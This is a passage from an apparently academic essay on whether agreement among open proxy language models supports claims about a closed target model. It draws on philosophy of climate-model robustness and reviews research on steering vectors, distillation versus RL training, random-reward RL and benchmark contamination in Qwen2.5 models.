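Dethier, in *Contrast Classes and Agreement in Climate Modeling*, accepts that agreement is of little use for the questions at the frontier of climate science, but he denies that the models' lack of independence is the reason. He starts from a formula that separates the strength of the individual results $e_i$ from their dependence on one another:

$$\frac{P(E\mid h)}{P(E\mid \text{not } h)}=\frac{S(E,h)}{S(E,\text{not } h)}\times\prod_i\frac{P(e_i\mid h)}{P(e_i\mid \text{not } h)}.$$

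Here $E$ is all the results together, and $S(E,h)$ is the probability of $E$ given $h$ divided by what that probability would be if the results were independent. Agreement confirms $h$ if each result favours $h$ and the penalty for dependence, $S(E,\text{not } h)/S(E,h)$, is smaller than the product of the results' individual likelihood ratios. In the example of three Qwen proxies with a one-in-five chance that the base model fixed their results, the penalty is about 2.9 and the product is 27, so the condition holds. It would also hold for three identical copies of one model, whose combined likelihood ratio is the same as that of a single copy.

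Agreement could count against $h$ only if at least one model were worse than chance, or if the whole group were much more likely to agree on falsehoods than on truths. Dethier considers both implausible for climate models, because scientists have tested them extensively against present-day data and would probably have noticed. He adds that climate models tend to err in different ways, so large errors usually occur alongside wide disagreement.

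To show that the support can also be substantial, he imagines ten models, each only 1.5 times as likely to indicate $h$ if $h$ is true as if $h$ is false, and sets the penalty for dependence at 5. The joint likelihood ratio is $1.5^{10}/5$, or about 12, which raises a prior probability of 0.5 to more than 0.9. He calls these assumptions overly pessimistic.

The penalty of 5 is low, however. For ten identical models it would be $1.5^9$, or about 38. Suppose instead that each model indicates $h$ with probability 0.6 if it is true and 0.4 if it is false, which gives the same ratio of 1.5, and that there is a one-in-five chance that a common cause makes all ten models give the same result. The penalty is then about 37 and the joint ratio only 1.56, so a probability of 0.5 rises to 0.61. Dethier is right that agreement among close relatives nearly always counts as some evidence, but how much depends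 on how the penalty grows as relatives are added, which a fixed penalty leaves out.

Dethier's defence also relies on the testing of climate models. He quotes Parker's considered view that the evidential status of individual modelling results about long-term change is "largely unknown", and replies that a reasonable person need not suspend judgment about models that scientists have checked so thoroughly. Interpretability researchers can give the same reply for claims about the proxies, which they can test as often as they like. They have no such checks to cite for the target's internals, so suspending judgment about those is harder to avoid.

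Dethier's own explanation of why agreement among climate models fails as evidence applies almost unchanged to proxy models. If every model puts climate sensitivity between 1.5 and 4.5°C, every model also puts it between 1 and 5°C. The models agree on both ranges, so their agreement can't favour the narrower one. Scientists doing frontier research mostly want to choose between overlapping answers like these. The IPCC's 2013 report, for instance, gave 1.5 to 4.5°C as the likely range, although its models' estimates ranged from 2.1 to 4.7°C and so didn't all fall within it.

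Claims about mechanisms overlap in the same way. If each proxy backtracks using a direction from its base model that works at layer 10, then the vaguer claim that each backtracks using something from its base model, at any location, is also true. Agreement supports either claim against its denial, but it gives no reason to prefer the detailed claim to the vague one. To choose between them, the researcher has to look at how the results vary, for instance at which layers the vector works in each proxy and how strongly.

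### A shared cause and a matching past

*Model robustness as a confirmatory virtue* (Lloyd, 2015) argued that philosophers should ask whether agreement among models supports the cause they all include. Philosophers had instead asked whether it supports the models' common output, and had demanded independent models. In Lloyd's main example, 14 climate models that included greenhouse gases reproduced 20th-century temperatures in 58 simulations, and their average closely followed the observed rise of about 0.8°C. Five models with only natural causes, such as volcanic eruptions, also agreed with one another across 19 simulations, but the temperatures they produced were too low.

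The natural-only models show that agreement alone is not enough. Lloyd's "model robustness" also requires that the common result match observations, that independent evidence support the shared cause, and that the models differ in their other assumptions, each of which must have some empirical support of its own. John Tyndall's 19th-century laboratory experiments provide independent evidence for the warming effect of greenhouse gases, and the models differ in how they represent clouds and ocean mixing. If the same cause keeps producing the right result in models that otherwise differ, Lloyd argues, scientists should become more confident that it is at work in the real climate. Because the models have to share that cause, her argument requires much less independence among them than the arguments Parker examined.

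Lloyd was writing about the causes of past warming and Parker about forecasts, so their conclusions are compatible. The weak point of Lloyd's argument is its reliance on models matching past observations, since modellers may have adjusted a model to the same observations later used to check it. She notes that Jeffrey Kiehl, a climate scientist she quotes in support, goes on to criticize this sort of inference. The argument is stronger where the match is detailed. Greenhouse warming has a distinctive pattern across the globe and from the surface to the stratosphere, which climate scientists call a fingerprint. This pattern differs sharply from the one solar or other natural warming would leave.

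With the proxies, the researcher can do what Lloyd describes and more. The shared cause is the direction that the reasoning models inherit from their base model, and the variation comes from their different training histories. Ablating the direction serves the same purpose as the natural-only models, because it shows whether backtracking continues without it.

She has only the target's text. Many mechanisms could produce backtracking, as the experiment with random noise showed, so observing it is like observing only that the temperature rose. She would need a fingerprint, meaning a detail of the text that the proxies produce while the mechanism is intact and lose when she ablates it. If the target's text had the same detail, that would be evidence about the target itself, and the transfer ceiling would not apply to that evidence. Even then, part of Lloyd's support would be missing. Carbon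 dioxide absorbs heat in the atmosphere as it did in Tyndall's laboratory, but no known law makes two companies' training runs reuse the same kind of direction.

### Agreement that a rival did not predict

In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water. He saw the same motion in pollen from other plants, which ruled out the special shape of the first grains as the cause, and in inorganic powders, which ruled out a vital force in living matter. Later experimenters changed the liquid, the container and the lighting. Schupbach points out in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* that most of these experiments were very similar and shared many possible sources of error, so they don't fit any usual definition of independence. But together they made a strong case that the motion came from the liquid itself.

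On Schupbach's account, a new agreeing result is valuable when the favoured hypothesis $H$ strongly predicts it and some surviving rival $H'$ strongly predicts its absence. The result then nearly eliminates the rival, and $H$ gains at least part of the rival's probability. The gain is larger if the rival was more plausible and fitted the earlier results better. Winsberg (2021), in *What does robustness teach us in climate science*, defends an explanatory account of this kind as the best way to understand varied evidence about the climate.

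Suppose that after the three Qwen proxies agree, the researcher assigns a probability of 0.5 to the general claim, 0.3 to the rival explanation that the mechanism is a quirk of Qwen's pretraining, and 0.2 to everything else. Finding the same result in a fourth Qwen model would not help decide between the first two explanations, since both predict it. If a Llama model also shows the result, the researcher can rule out the quirk, and the probability of the general claim rises to at least 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71.

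Schupbach's derivation assumes that each hypothesis makes the new result either almost certain or almost impossible. Proxy models fit this assumption less well. If the Llama model would show the result with probability 0.3 if the Qwen finding was a quirk, and 0.9 otherwise, the probability of the general claim rises only to about 0.63. The account also cannot rule out rival hypotheses that nobody has thought of.

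Still, it is more useful than a measure of relatedness for choosing proxies. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B shares its base model with the distilled sibling, so it would add nothing to a count of model families. But it is the right model to examine if the explanation still to be ruled out is that the distilled sibling's backtracking came from R1's prose. If that explanation is instead a quirk of the Qwen base, the researcher needs a model with a different base.

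Agreement among open proxy models cannot rule out the possibility that the target's developer trained the mechanism away, or built a different one, while open models in general kept it. This hypothesis predicts the same result in every proxy as the hypothesis that the target has the mechanism, so testing more proxies cannot distinguish between them. Climate scientists face a similar problem when all their models omit the same process, but they can eventually compare a forecast with the actual climate, whereas a company may never release its model's weights.

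## RL-trained and distilled reasoning models built on the same bases

Models that share a base can still use it differently, and the Qwen2.5-32B family can be used to test this directly. In the final version of *Base Models Know How to Reason* (ICML 2026), Venhoff and colleagues examined nine pairs of a base model and a reasoning model trained from it. They measured how much of the reasoning model's advantage the base could reproduce with its own weights if the right kind of reasoning step was triggered at the right moment. A high figure would support the researcher's claim about her target, because it would mean reasoning training mostly puts existing mechanisms to use.

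Four of the nine reasoning models were trained only by imitation. These are the DeepSeek-R1-Distill models with 1.5, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and the 8-billion one is the Llama model from the backtracking experiment. The four Open-Reasoner-Zero models, with 0.5, 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, were trained only by RL. The ninth model, QwQ-32B, was trained by both methods.

### How the hybrid model works

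The first step was to sort the reasoning into kinds. The reasoning models answered 12,102 exam questions, which produced 430,122 sentences. Venhoff and colleagues averaged the activations over each sentence to get a vector $x$ and trained an SAE to compress and rebuild it:

$$z=\text{TopK}\bigl(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{enc}})\bigr),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

TopK keeps the three largest entries and sets the others to zero, and training makes $\hat{x}$ as close to $x$ as possible. SAEs in interpretability usually have many more features than the activations have dimensions, but these had between 5 and 50, so each could learn only a few broad kinds of sentence. OpenAI's o4-mini then titled each kind from examples. The ten categories for Open-Reasoner-Zero-0.5B include "Answer Declarations" and "Symbolic Derivation".

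The team retrained one SAE with five random seeds and matched the categories between each pair of runs. On average, 93 percent of categories had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with their counterparts. That threshold may be easy to pass, because the team also reports similarities near 1 between different categories of the same SAE. A human annotator titled 15 categories without seeing o4-mini's titles, and the two sets of titles agreed fully for eight categories and partly for six.

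Each reasoning model has its own SAE, and o4-mini chose the category titles. If two models both have a category for arithmetic, their titles match, which is much weaker than agreement in internal representations.

The next step was to find a steering vector for each category in the base model. The reasoning model wrote solutions to 9,794 questions, and the base model processed the same text. Wherever the base's most likely next token differed from the one the reasoning model had written, the position became a candidate for steering, and the SAE assigned it a category $c$. Training then looked for a vector $V_c$ and a coefficient $\alpha$ that would make the reasoning model's token more likely when added to the base's activation $h$:

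$$h' = h+\alpha(h,c)\,V_c.$$

A small network calculates $\alpha$ from the activation. The base model's own weights never change.

In the resulting hybrid model, the base model writes the text while the reasoning model processes it in parallel. The SAE uses the reasoning model's activations to identify which kind of step should come next. When it triggers steering, the hybrid adds the corresponding vector to the base model's activations. The prompt contains only the question and a bare instruction to answer it, so that any elaborate reasoning has to come from the vectors.

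One test problem was to find the largest possible value of $|a|+|b|+|c|$ when $|ax^2+bx+c|\le 1$ for every $x$ from 0 to 1. Qwen2.5-32B got it wrong on its own. With steering from Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B at about 12 percent of tokens, it first arrived at 1, wrote that this seemed too low, tried $a=8$, $b=-8$, $c=1$ and reached the correct answer, 17. The steering categories were mostly calculation and breaking the problem into parts, so a model can evidently reconsider an answer without a vector made for that purpose.

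The measure of success is the share of the accuracy gap that the hybrid recovers:

$$R=\frac{A_{\text{hybrid}}-A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{reasoning}}-A_{\text{base}}}.$$

If the base solves 60 percent of problems, the reasoning model 80 percent and the hybrid 75 percent, the hybrid has recovered 75 percent of the gap.

### Three descendants of one base

On average, the hybrid recovered about 76 percent of the gap for the four RL-trained models and 11 percent for the four distilled ones. The 76 percent figure is a mean over three benchmarks: GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH500 (500 competition problems), and another 1,000 problems from the same pool as MATH500. The 11 percent figure matches the mean over GSM8K and MATH500 only. The mean over all three would be about 8.5 percent.

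The eight models provide less evidence than their number suggests, because one team trained all the RL models with one recipe and all the distilled models imitated one teacher. The groups' bases also differ, since the RL models all started from general Qwen2.5 models, while one distilled model started from Llama and another from a version of Qwen specialized in mathematics. The comparison at 32 billion parameters is more informative because all three reasoning models started from the same weights.

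| Model built on Qwen2.5-32B | Training | Recovered, GSM8K | Recovered, MATH500 | Tokens steered, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | RL only | 93.6% | 59.8% | 12.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | imitation only | 31.8% | 14.8% | 23.4% |
| QwQ-32B | imitation, then RL | 29.1% | 14.3% | 22.7% |

On MATH500, the hybrid recovered about four times as much of the gap for Open-Reasoner-Zero as for either of the other two models. Their shared base can't account for this difference, so the three models don't behave like a single proxy on this question.

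The hybrid also did not steer less often where it recovered less. It steered the base about twice as often with the distilled model and QwQ as with Open-Reasoner-Zero. The average coefficient was about twice as large for Open-Reasoner-Zero as for the distilled model, but the coefficients are hard to compare because the vectors can differ in length.

The hybrid may be getting answers from the reasoning model, which influences the choice of category at every steered token. Its accuracy would then be due to the reasoning model rather than to mechanisms in the base. In the paper's first version, Venhoff and colleagues replied that 15 vectors carry too little information for this. Their reply seems too quick, because a choice among 15 categories can carry almost 4 bits, and 60 such choices in one solution can carry over 200, far more than a short numerical answer needs. But the hybrid steered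 more often with the distilled model and QwQ, so a leak should have helped them more. A leak is therefore an unlikely explanation for the split.

### Why "RL-trained" is too coarse a label

QwQ's result is the most useful one for the researcher because it suggests that RL is not enough to produce high recovery. QwQ's figures are within three percentage points of the distilled model's on both benchmarks, not close to Open-Reasoner-Zero's. QwQ and the distilled model were both trained to imitate written reasoning, and Open-Reasoner-Zero was not. The pattern is only suggestive, because there is one model of each kind and the three also differ in training data and probably in the amount of training.

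*Select and Improve* (2026) offers a possible explanation. In its experiments, models first learned by imitation to reason forwards, backwards or both ways, and then went through RL. A model that had learned both ways quickly learned to reason forwards on one type of problem and backwards on the other. Models that had learned only one way improved for a while, but their accuracy on harder problems levelled off at about 60 percent for forward reasoning and 50 percent for backward reasoning. RL chose among strategies and improved them, but the strategies came from the imitation stage. If the same happened in QwQ, its RL would have refined what it had learned by imitation, and it would look like a distilled model in Venhoff and colleagues' test.

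This affects which proxy can represent the target. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes imitation followed by RL as the dominant recipe for reasoning models since DeepSeek-R1. A model that a company says it trained with reinforcement learning is therefore more likely to resemble QwQ than Open-Reasoner-Zero in this respect. The researcher would be wrong to cite Open-Reasoner-Zero's 59.8 percent as evidence about such a target merely because both models are "RL-trained".

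She would also be wrong to conclude from QwQ's 14.3 percent that imitation had built new mechanisms. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that low recovery may reflect the limits of their method. The hybrid can add only one vector per category at one layer, so it would miss an existing mechanism that needed several coordinated changes. The vectors' training solutions also stopped at 2,048 tokens. If a model's solutions usually run longer, the training text omits their later parts, where the model may do much of its checking and backtracking.

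The measure complicates the comparison because it divides the hybrid's gain over the base by the reasoning model's gain. A 12-point gain by the hybrid recovers 60 percent of a 20-point gap but only 40 percent of a 30-point gap. The gaps may also differ in kind. For two of the four distilled pairs and for QwQ's pair, one of the three most frequent steering categories concerns the model's comments on its own reasoning, with titles such as "Meta-Cognitive Check-ins". No Open-Reasoner-Zero model has such a category in its top three, which are mostly about calculation, planning and stating answers. A base model that already calculates well may be easier to steer into calculating than into commenting on its progress.

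High recovery is better evidence for the researcher's claim than low recovery is against it, because a hybrid may fail if the vectors are poor. A hybrid that reaches the reasoning model's accuracy shows that the base can carry out the steps well enough.

### What changed between the two versions of the study

The first version of the paper, from October 2025, reported that the hybrid recovered "up to 91%" of the gap and concluded that RL mainly teaches models when to use skills they already have. It covered five pairs: the four distilled models and QwQ-32B. The 91 percent was QwQ's result on MATH500, and this version described QwQ as trained directly by RL. The final version classifies QwQ as mixed and reports 14.3 percent recovery for it on the same benchmark.

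The distilled 32B model's result fell too, from 57.1 to 14.8 percent on MATH500 and from 81.8 to 31.8 percent on GSM8K. QwQ's result on GSM8K fell from 57.9 to 29.1 percent. Both versions used the same pairs of models, so the drop must have come from the procedure or the evaluation. The first version used a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Its hybrid tried several steering strengths at each step and kept the token to which the reasoning model assigned the highest probability, which gave the reasoning model more influence over the text than the final version's coefficient network does. The hybrid also added a general "bias vector", which the team had trained on random stretches of reasoning to capture common features such as writing in the first person. The final version's training procedure includes only the category vectors and their coefficients.

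The first version's ablations suggest that the bias vector was important. The team ran them with QwQ on MATH500, where the base scored 63.4 percent, the full hybrid 84.4 and QwQ 86.4:

| Version of the hybrid | Accuracy | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 84.4% | 91% |
| Bias vector only | 76.8% | 58% |
| Categories chosen at random | 77.8% | 63% |
| Random vectors in place of trained ones | 77.2% | 60% |

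Venhoff and colleagues took these results as evidence that the specific vectors and their timing both matter. They do, but they account for only about 30 percent of the gap. The hybrid recovered roughly 60 percent of the gap without the right category vectors at the right times, so the 91 percent figure overstates how much the base gained from having particular reasoning mechanisms triggered.

On GSM8K, the distilled 32B model beat its base by only 2.2 percentage points, so a one-point change in the hybrid's score would have changed its recovery by 45 percentage points. For the 1.5B pair, the reasoning model and the hybrid both scored 3 points below the base. The formula would give 100 percent recovery in that case, but the table lists 0, which is sensible.

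In the first version, the two largest distilled models did best on MATH500. Recovery was 17.7 percent for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 3.5 percent for the 8-billion Llama model, and 58.2 and 57.1 percent for the 14-billion and 32-billion models. The team suggested that steering directions may be less clean in small models. The final figures are consistent with a similar trend among distilled models. The 32-billion model averaged 23 percent over GSM8K and MATH500, and the group averaged 11 percent, so the other three must have averaged about 7 percent. Among the RL-trained models, however, the largest averaged 77 percent on the same benchmarks, close to its group's average. The smaller ones must therefore have done about as well, so size can't explain the difference between the groups.

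The Open-Reasoner-Zero models provide most of the final version's support for its title, but adding them also narrowed the claim. The paper's 2025 conclusion covered reasoning models in general, whereas the 2026 results support it mainly for models trained by RL directly from the base. All five original pairs had gone through the same procedure, so whatever raised the recovery in one probably raised it in others, and their apparent agreement was partly due to that procedure.

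### Other evidence on imitation and reinforcement learning

The 32B comparison holds the base fixed but not the training data. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) addresses that confound by training one model by imitation and another by RL from the same base and on the same dataset, first with Qwen3-4B-Base and then with Qwen2.5-7B. The RL models did well across mathematics, science and common-sense questions, while the imitation models sometimes lost general abilities. The two methods can thus produce models that perform differently even when the base and the data are identical, but benchmark scores don't reveal the mechanisms behind those differences.

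*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) compares the internal effects of imitation and RL on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model already trained to follow instructions, using science questions. It measures how much of a task's circuit, the set of components most responsible for performing the task, survives further training. RL preserved more of the original circuit, and the RL model shared more attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in the text, with the starting model than the imitation model did. This fits Venhoff and colleagues' split. But the RL model also improved less at the new task, so some of the preservation may just reflect that it learned less, and the result comes from one model and one kind of question.

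*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) reports contrary evidence that imitation (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT) can generalize as well as RL, given enough examples from a suitable source. That would make "distilled" as coarse a label as "RL-trained", since two distilled models could differ because of what they imitated.

Whether a model learns to backtrack by imitation depends on the examples. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), another survey, cites work in which models that imitated only the shortest correct solutions did not learn to backtrack, while models trained by RL did. R1's solutions contain plenty of backtracking, so the models distilled from it had examples to copy. The same survey reports several studies which suggest that imitation mainly reshapes a model's behaviour without creating new reasoning abilities. If they are right, the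 low recovery for distilled models is probably better evidence about steering than about new mechanisms.

Researchers also disagree about whether RL gives a model new abilities. According to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, some have found that a base model solves as many problems as its RL-trained descendant if it is allowed enough attempts, which would mean that RL only makes existing abilities more reliable. Others have found solutions after RL that were absent from the base. On balance, the 2026 evidence that RL and imitation differ is stronger than the evidence that RL reuses old mechanisms while imitation builds new ones.

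### A shared direction with different effects

The Llama experiment further complicates that explanation because it found that a distilled model reused a direction from its base model. That direction made the distilled model backtrack but did not have this effect on the base model.

Ward and colleagues also checked whether the direction just promotes words like "wait". Using the logit lens, they compared it with the directions the model uses to choose its output words, and found that the base model's layer-10 direction did not directly favour "wait" or "but". Some directions from later layers did, but they were worse at producing backtracking. Ward and colleagues conjecture that the layer-10 direction represents a more abstract concept, which the two models use differently. Adding it produced backtracking at moderate strengths but not at small ones, so they suspect that backtracking depends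 on several such signals together.

This looks inconsistent with the hybrid model, in which vectors added to a base model do bring out reasoning. Both studies include the same Llama pair, but the teams made their vectors differently. Ward and colleagues subtracted one average activation from another, so their vector describes something already present in the activations before the model backtracked. Venhoff and colleagues trained their vectors to make the base model produce the reasoning model's next words, so these vectors may work through a mechanism that the reasoning model never uses.

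The two methods therefore support different parts of the researcher's claim. Trained vectors can show that the base can perform a step, but not that the reasoning model performs it the same way. Ward and colleagues' vector links the two models' representations, but does not show how much of the mechanism that responds to it came from fine-tuning. Their results support a somewhat weaker claim than the researcher's, namely that the base supplied an ingredient of backtracking and fine-tuning added at least part of the response to that ingredient.

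A researcher could combine the two lines of work by repeating the Llama experiment in the Qwen family, taking a direction from Qwen2.5-32B and adding it to each of its three descendants. If this made Open-Reasoner-Zero backtrack, it would show that a model can come to use the base's representation in this way without being trained to imitate text. If it worked only in the distilled model and QwQ, their response to the direction would more likely have come from the text they were trained to imitate.

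### A teacher in common

Proxies with different bases are not independent if they learned from the same teacher. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) tested three distilled models, one built on Llama and two on Qwen. The models solved 500 tasks in ten categories, from mathematical logic to lateral thinking, and GPT-4o marked the sentences in which the models backtracked, expressed uncertainty or tested an example. The team made a steering vector for each behaviour by subtracting average activations. They chose the layer using attribution patching, which estimates from the model's gradients how much adding a vector at a given layer would change the next word.

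They then tried the vectors on 50 new tasks. Adding the backtracking vector made the models backtrack more, and subtracting it made them backtrack less. The vectors for uncertainty and for testing examples worked the same way. The team described this control as consistent across architectures.

The three models come from two base families, so a quirk of Qwen's pretraining is a less likely explanation for their agreement. But all three learned to reason from R1's solutions. They may represent backtracking along a single direction because reasoning models generally do, or because R1's text marks backtracking so regularly, with words like "wait", that any network trained to predict that text would learn such a direction. In the probability calculation, a shared teacher, like a shared base, increases the chance $c$ that one cause determined all the results.

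*ReJump* (2025) represents a model's solution as a tree of steps with jumps between them. In most cases, it found that a distilled model's reasoning was structured more like its teacher's than like its base's, which is evidence that distillation passes on the teacher's habits. A looser comparison in the paper found that QwQ-32B explored and verified more than DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. These two models, which had nearly equal recovery in the hybrid test, thus appear to differ in their outputs, although their training data differed too.

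The layers that the steering team chose suggest that the base still matters. The backtracking vector had its largest estimated effect at layer 12 of 32 in the Llama model (38 percent of the network's depth), layer 17 of 28 in the small Qwen model (61 percent) and layer 29 of 48 in the larger one (60 percent). The relative depth is nearly the same in the two Qwen models, although they differ greatly in size, and is much lower in the Llama model.

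*From Reasoning to Answer* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in a different mechanism. It examined how three models distilled from R1 use their reasoning when they write the final answer, and identified attention heads that follow the reasoning from beginning to end as the model writes, often stopping near words such as "wait". These heads were concentrated in layers 8 to 16 of 32 in the Llama model, and in layers 14 to 22 and 12 to 20 of 28 in the two Qwen models, so they again sit later in Qwen than in Llama. Each study included only one Llama model, so the difference could be chance, but it would make sense if R1's text determined what the distilled models do and the base determined where in the network they do it. In that case, a researcher studying a target with an unknown base could hope to predict that a backtracking direction exists, but not where it is.

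R1's weights are open, so Zhang and colleagues could compare the students with their teacher. When they let the models reason before answering, accuracy on MATH500 rose by about 10 percentage points for the students but by about 5 for R1. On questions outside mathematics, R1 gained only marginally, and the students gained more. If R1 had been a private target, researchers using three proxies distilled from it would have seen the proxies agree but would still have overestimated how much R1 benefits from reasoning. The difference may be due to R1 being far larger than any of its students, but an unknown target may also be far larger than its proxies.

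To test whether a result depends on the teacher, a researcher needs a model that was trained differently. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) studies how early DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B settles on an answer while it reasons, then extends the test to two other models derived from Qwen2.5-32B. One is Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which was never trained to imitate long reasoning, and the other is Nemotron-32B, which the paper describes as trained with RL. QwQ-32B is described the same way, so before treating Nemotron as a model without a teacher, the researcher would have to check whether it first imitated another model's solutions.

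## Random-reward training: agreement produced by a shared base

A shared base model can produce agreement between studies as well as between sibling models. In 2025 several teams reported that reinforcement learning had improved a model's mathematics even though the reward carried little or no information about which answers were right. Most of these successes came from Qwen2.5 models, and the methods often failed on other models.

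The usual method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which scores each solution 1 or 0 by its final answer, as in the training of Open-Reasoner-Zero. An algorithm called GRPO compares solutions to the same problem, then makes those that scored above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaced this scoring with a coin toss, so each solution had a 50% chance of scoring 1, whatever it contained. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Qwen2.5 specialized in mathematics, on these random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards.

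Other uninformative rewards worked too. Shao and colleagues got a 24.1-point gain from rewarding a wrong answer and a 13.8-point gain from rewarding any solution that used the required format. But Llama and OLMo2 models gained little from random rewards or got worse.

### How a Qwen result came to look general

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists other methods, less extreme than random rewards, that researchers had tried mainly on Qwen2.5. Some trained the model on a handful of examples or on problems without answers, and others rewarded it for confidence or self-consistency. Some of these methods matched or beat training with stronger supervision.

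Different teams had used different rewards and got similar results, so together the papers looked like varied evidence that RL needs hardly any information to bring out a model's reasoning. But a quirk of Qwen2.5's pretraining that made it respond to almost any reward would also explain all of these successes. Testing a different base model could separate the two explanations, and according to Wu and colleagues, the methods did not transfer to Llama or OLMo.

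One such failure can matter more than a success. In the earlier illustrative example of a Qwen quirk, a success on Llama raised the probability of the general claim only from 0.5 to about 0.63. A failure would lower it to about 0.18 and raise the probability of a Qwen quirk from 0.3 to 0.75.

Qwen also tolerates faulty rewards unusually well. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of such faults, cites an experiment that flipped the rewards for 40 percent of the training questions. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72 percent on MATH-500, compared with 76 percent with no flips. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the experimenters flipped 30 percent. Anyone who tested only Qwen would have concluded that RL is robust to bad labels.

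### A habit of writing code

Shao and colleagues trace the gain to Qwen2.5-Math's existing tendency to work through problems by writing Python code, although nothing runs the code. Nathan Lambert, one of the paper's authors, writes in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* that the share of such solutions rose from about 65 percent to over 90 percent under spurious rewards, and that accuracy rose with it. On this view, much of the training just makes the model use its best strategy more often.

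Random rewards can't favour code by themselves, since they reward every strategy equally often. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the bias to clipping, a feature of GRPO that limits how far an update can usefully move a token's probability, typically to within 20 percent of its old value. Under random rewards, clipping on average pulls a token's probability back up if it falls below the lower limit and back down if it rises above the upper one. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a token with a probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only the upward pull ever applies. A token at 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6 and can cross either. Training therefore strengthens whatever the model was already very likely to write.

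Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards without clipping, its accuracy often improved, and with clipping it sometimes declined. They also calculated that the ordinary part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the part due to clipping, which affected no more than 0.2 percent of tokens. The calculation is weaker evidence than the training runs, because with random rewards the ordinary part pushes in random directions, and a much smaller but consistent push could still matter.

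### Leaked problems

Wu and colleagues proposed that Qwen2.5 had seen the test. Its developers pretrained it on a huge amount of web text, which may have included benchmark problems with their solutions. To check, the team gave models the first 60 percent of each problem and counted how often they completed the rest word for word:

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
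| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6 percent of the truncated MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4 percent for Llama. On LiveMathBench, which is newer than Qwen2.5, Qwen scored 2 percent and Llama 1 percent. This pattern is hard to explain without contamination, meaning that test problems were in the training data.

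Wu and colleagues tested whether contamination also explains the gains from random rewards by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on newly generated arithmetic problems that could not have leaked. Because the answers often had many decimal places, the reward depended on how close the model's answer was. Correct rewards produced steady improvement. Random rewards gave at most small, unstable gains on five-step problems, and these largely disappeared on ten-step problems. The researchers concluded that mathematical strength could not explain the original gains from random rewards, since a strong model should have benefited on clean problems too.

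That conclusion goes a little too far, because the arithmetic problems differ from MATH-500 in more ways than being new. On ten-step problems, the model was much less sure of its next token, with typical probabilities around 0.5. According to the clipping argument, random rewards should have little effect at that level of uncertainty, even if the uncertainty is unrelated to leaks.

Some of the apparent gain may come from a low starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that several claims about RL, including this one, rest on evaluations that understate the model's ability before RL. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's official chat template sharply lowers the base model's score, and that much of the gain from RL only brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B back to its score without the template. In a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, Shao's team reports that a "spurious prompt"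 alone improved the model's MATH-500 result by 19.4 percent over the default prompt. If changing the prompt can raise the score that much, a model could make a large gain under random rewards without learning any mathematics.

### Whether strong models benefit

Chen and colleagues think that what matters is how good the model already is at the problems. Suppose it writes $G$ solutions, of which $n_c$ are correct. They measure the damage done by random rewards as the push towards correct solutions that accurate rewards would have given, minus the push that random ones give. Its expected value is

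$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta]=\frac{n_c\,(G-n_c)}{G}.$$

With 16 solutions, the expected damage is 4 when half are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. Training should therefore be steadier for a strong model, which fits the smoother curves that Chen and colleagues saw in models starting near 70 percent accuracy. But the expected damage is also 1.75 when only 2 solutions are correct. Random rewards give no push on average, so the damage equals the entire push that accurate rewards would have given. The formula can explain why a strong model loses little, but some other process must account for the improvement.

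Their experiments are more persuasive than the formula. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the model from the backtracking experiment, improved under random rewards both with and without clipping. Without clipping, it went from 65.6 to 76.6 percent on MATH-500 within 100 steps, before training broke down at around step 150. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which is weaker but may be just as contaminated, showed no similar gain. When the team switched to harder competition problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B stopped improving, while QwQ-32B and the distilled Llama model still made early gains.

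Chen and colleagues present these results as covering the Qwen-Math, Llama and QwQ families. But QwQ-32B, like Qwen-Math, descends from Qwen2.5, so only the Llama model has a different base. That model learned to reason from R1's solutions, and Chen and colleagues say that both its base and R1 show contamination on MATH-500. Wu and colleagues' 3.8 percent suggests that the Llama base had memorized little, but training on R1's solutions could have added more memorized material. The Llama result therefore shows that random rewards can help a model with a different base, but it doesn't settle whether contamination is necessary.

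### The mechanism inside Qwen2.5-Math

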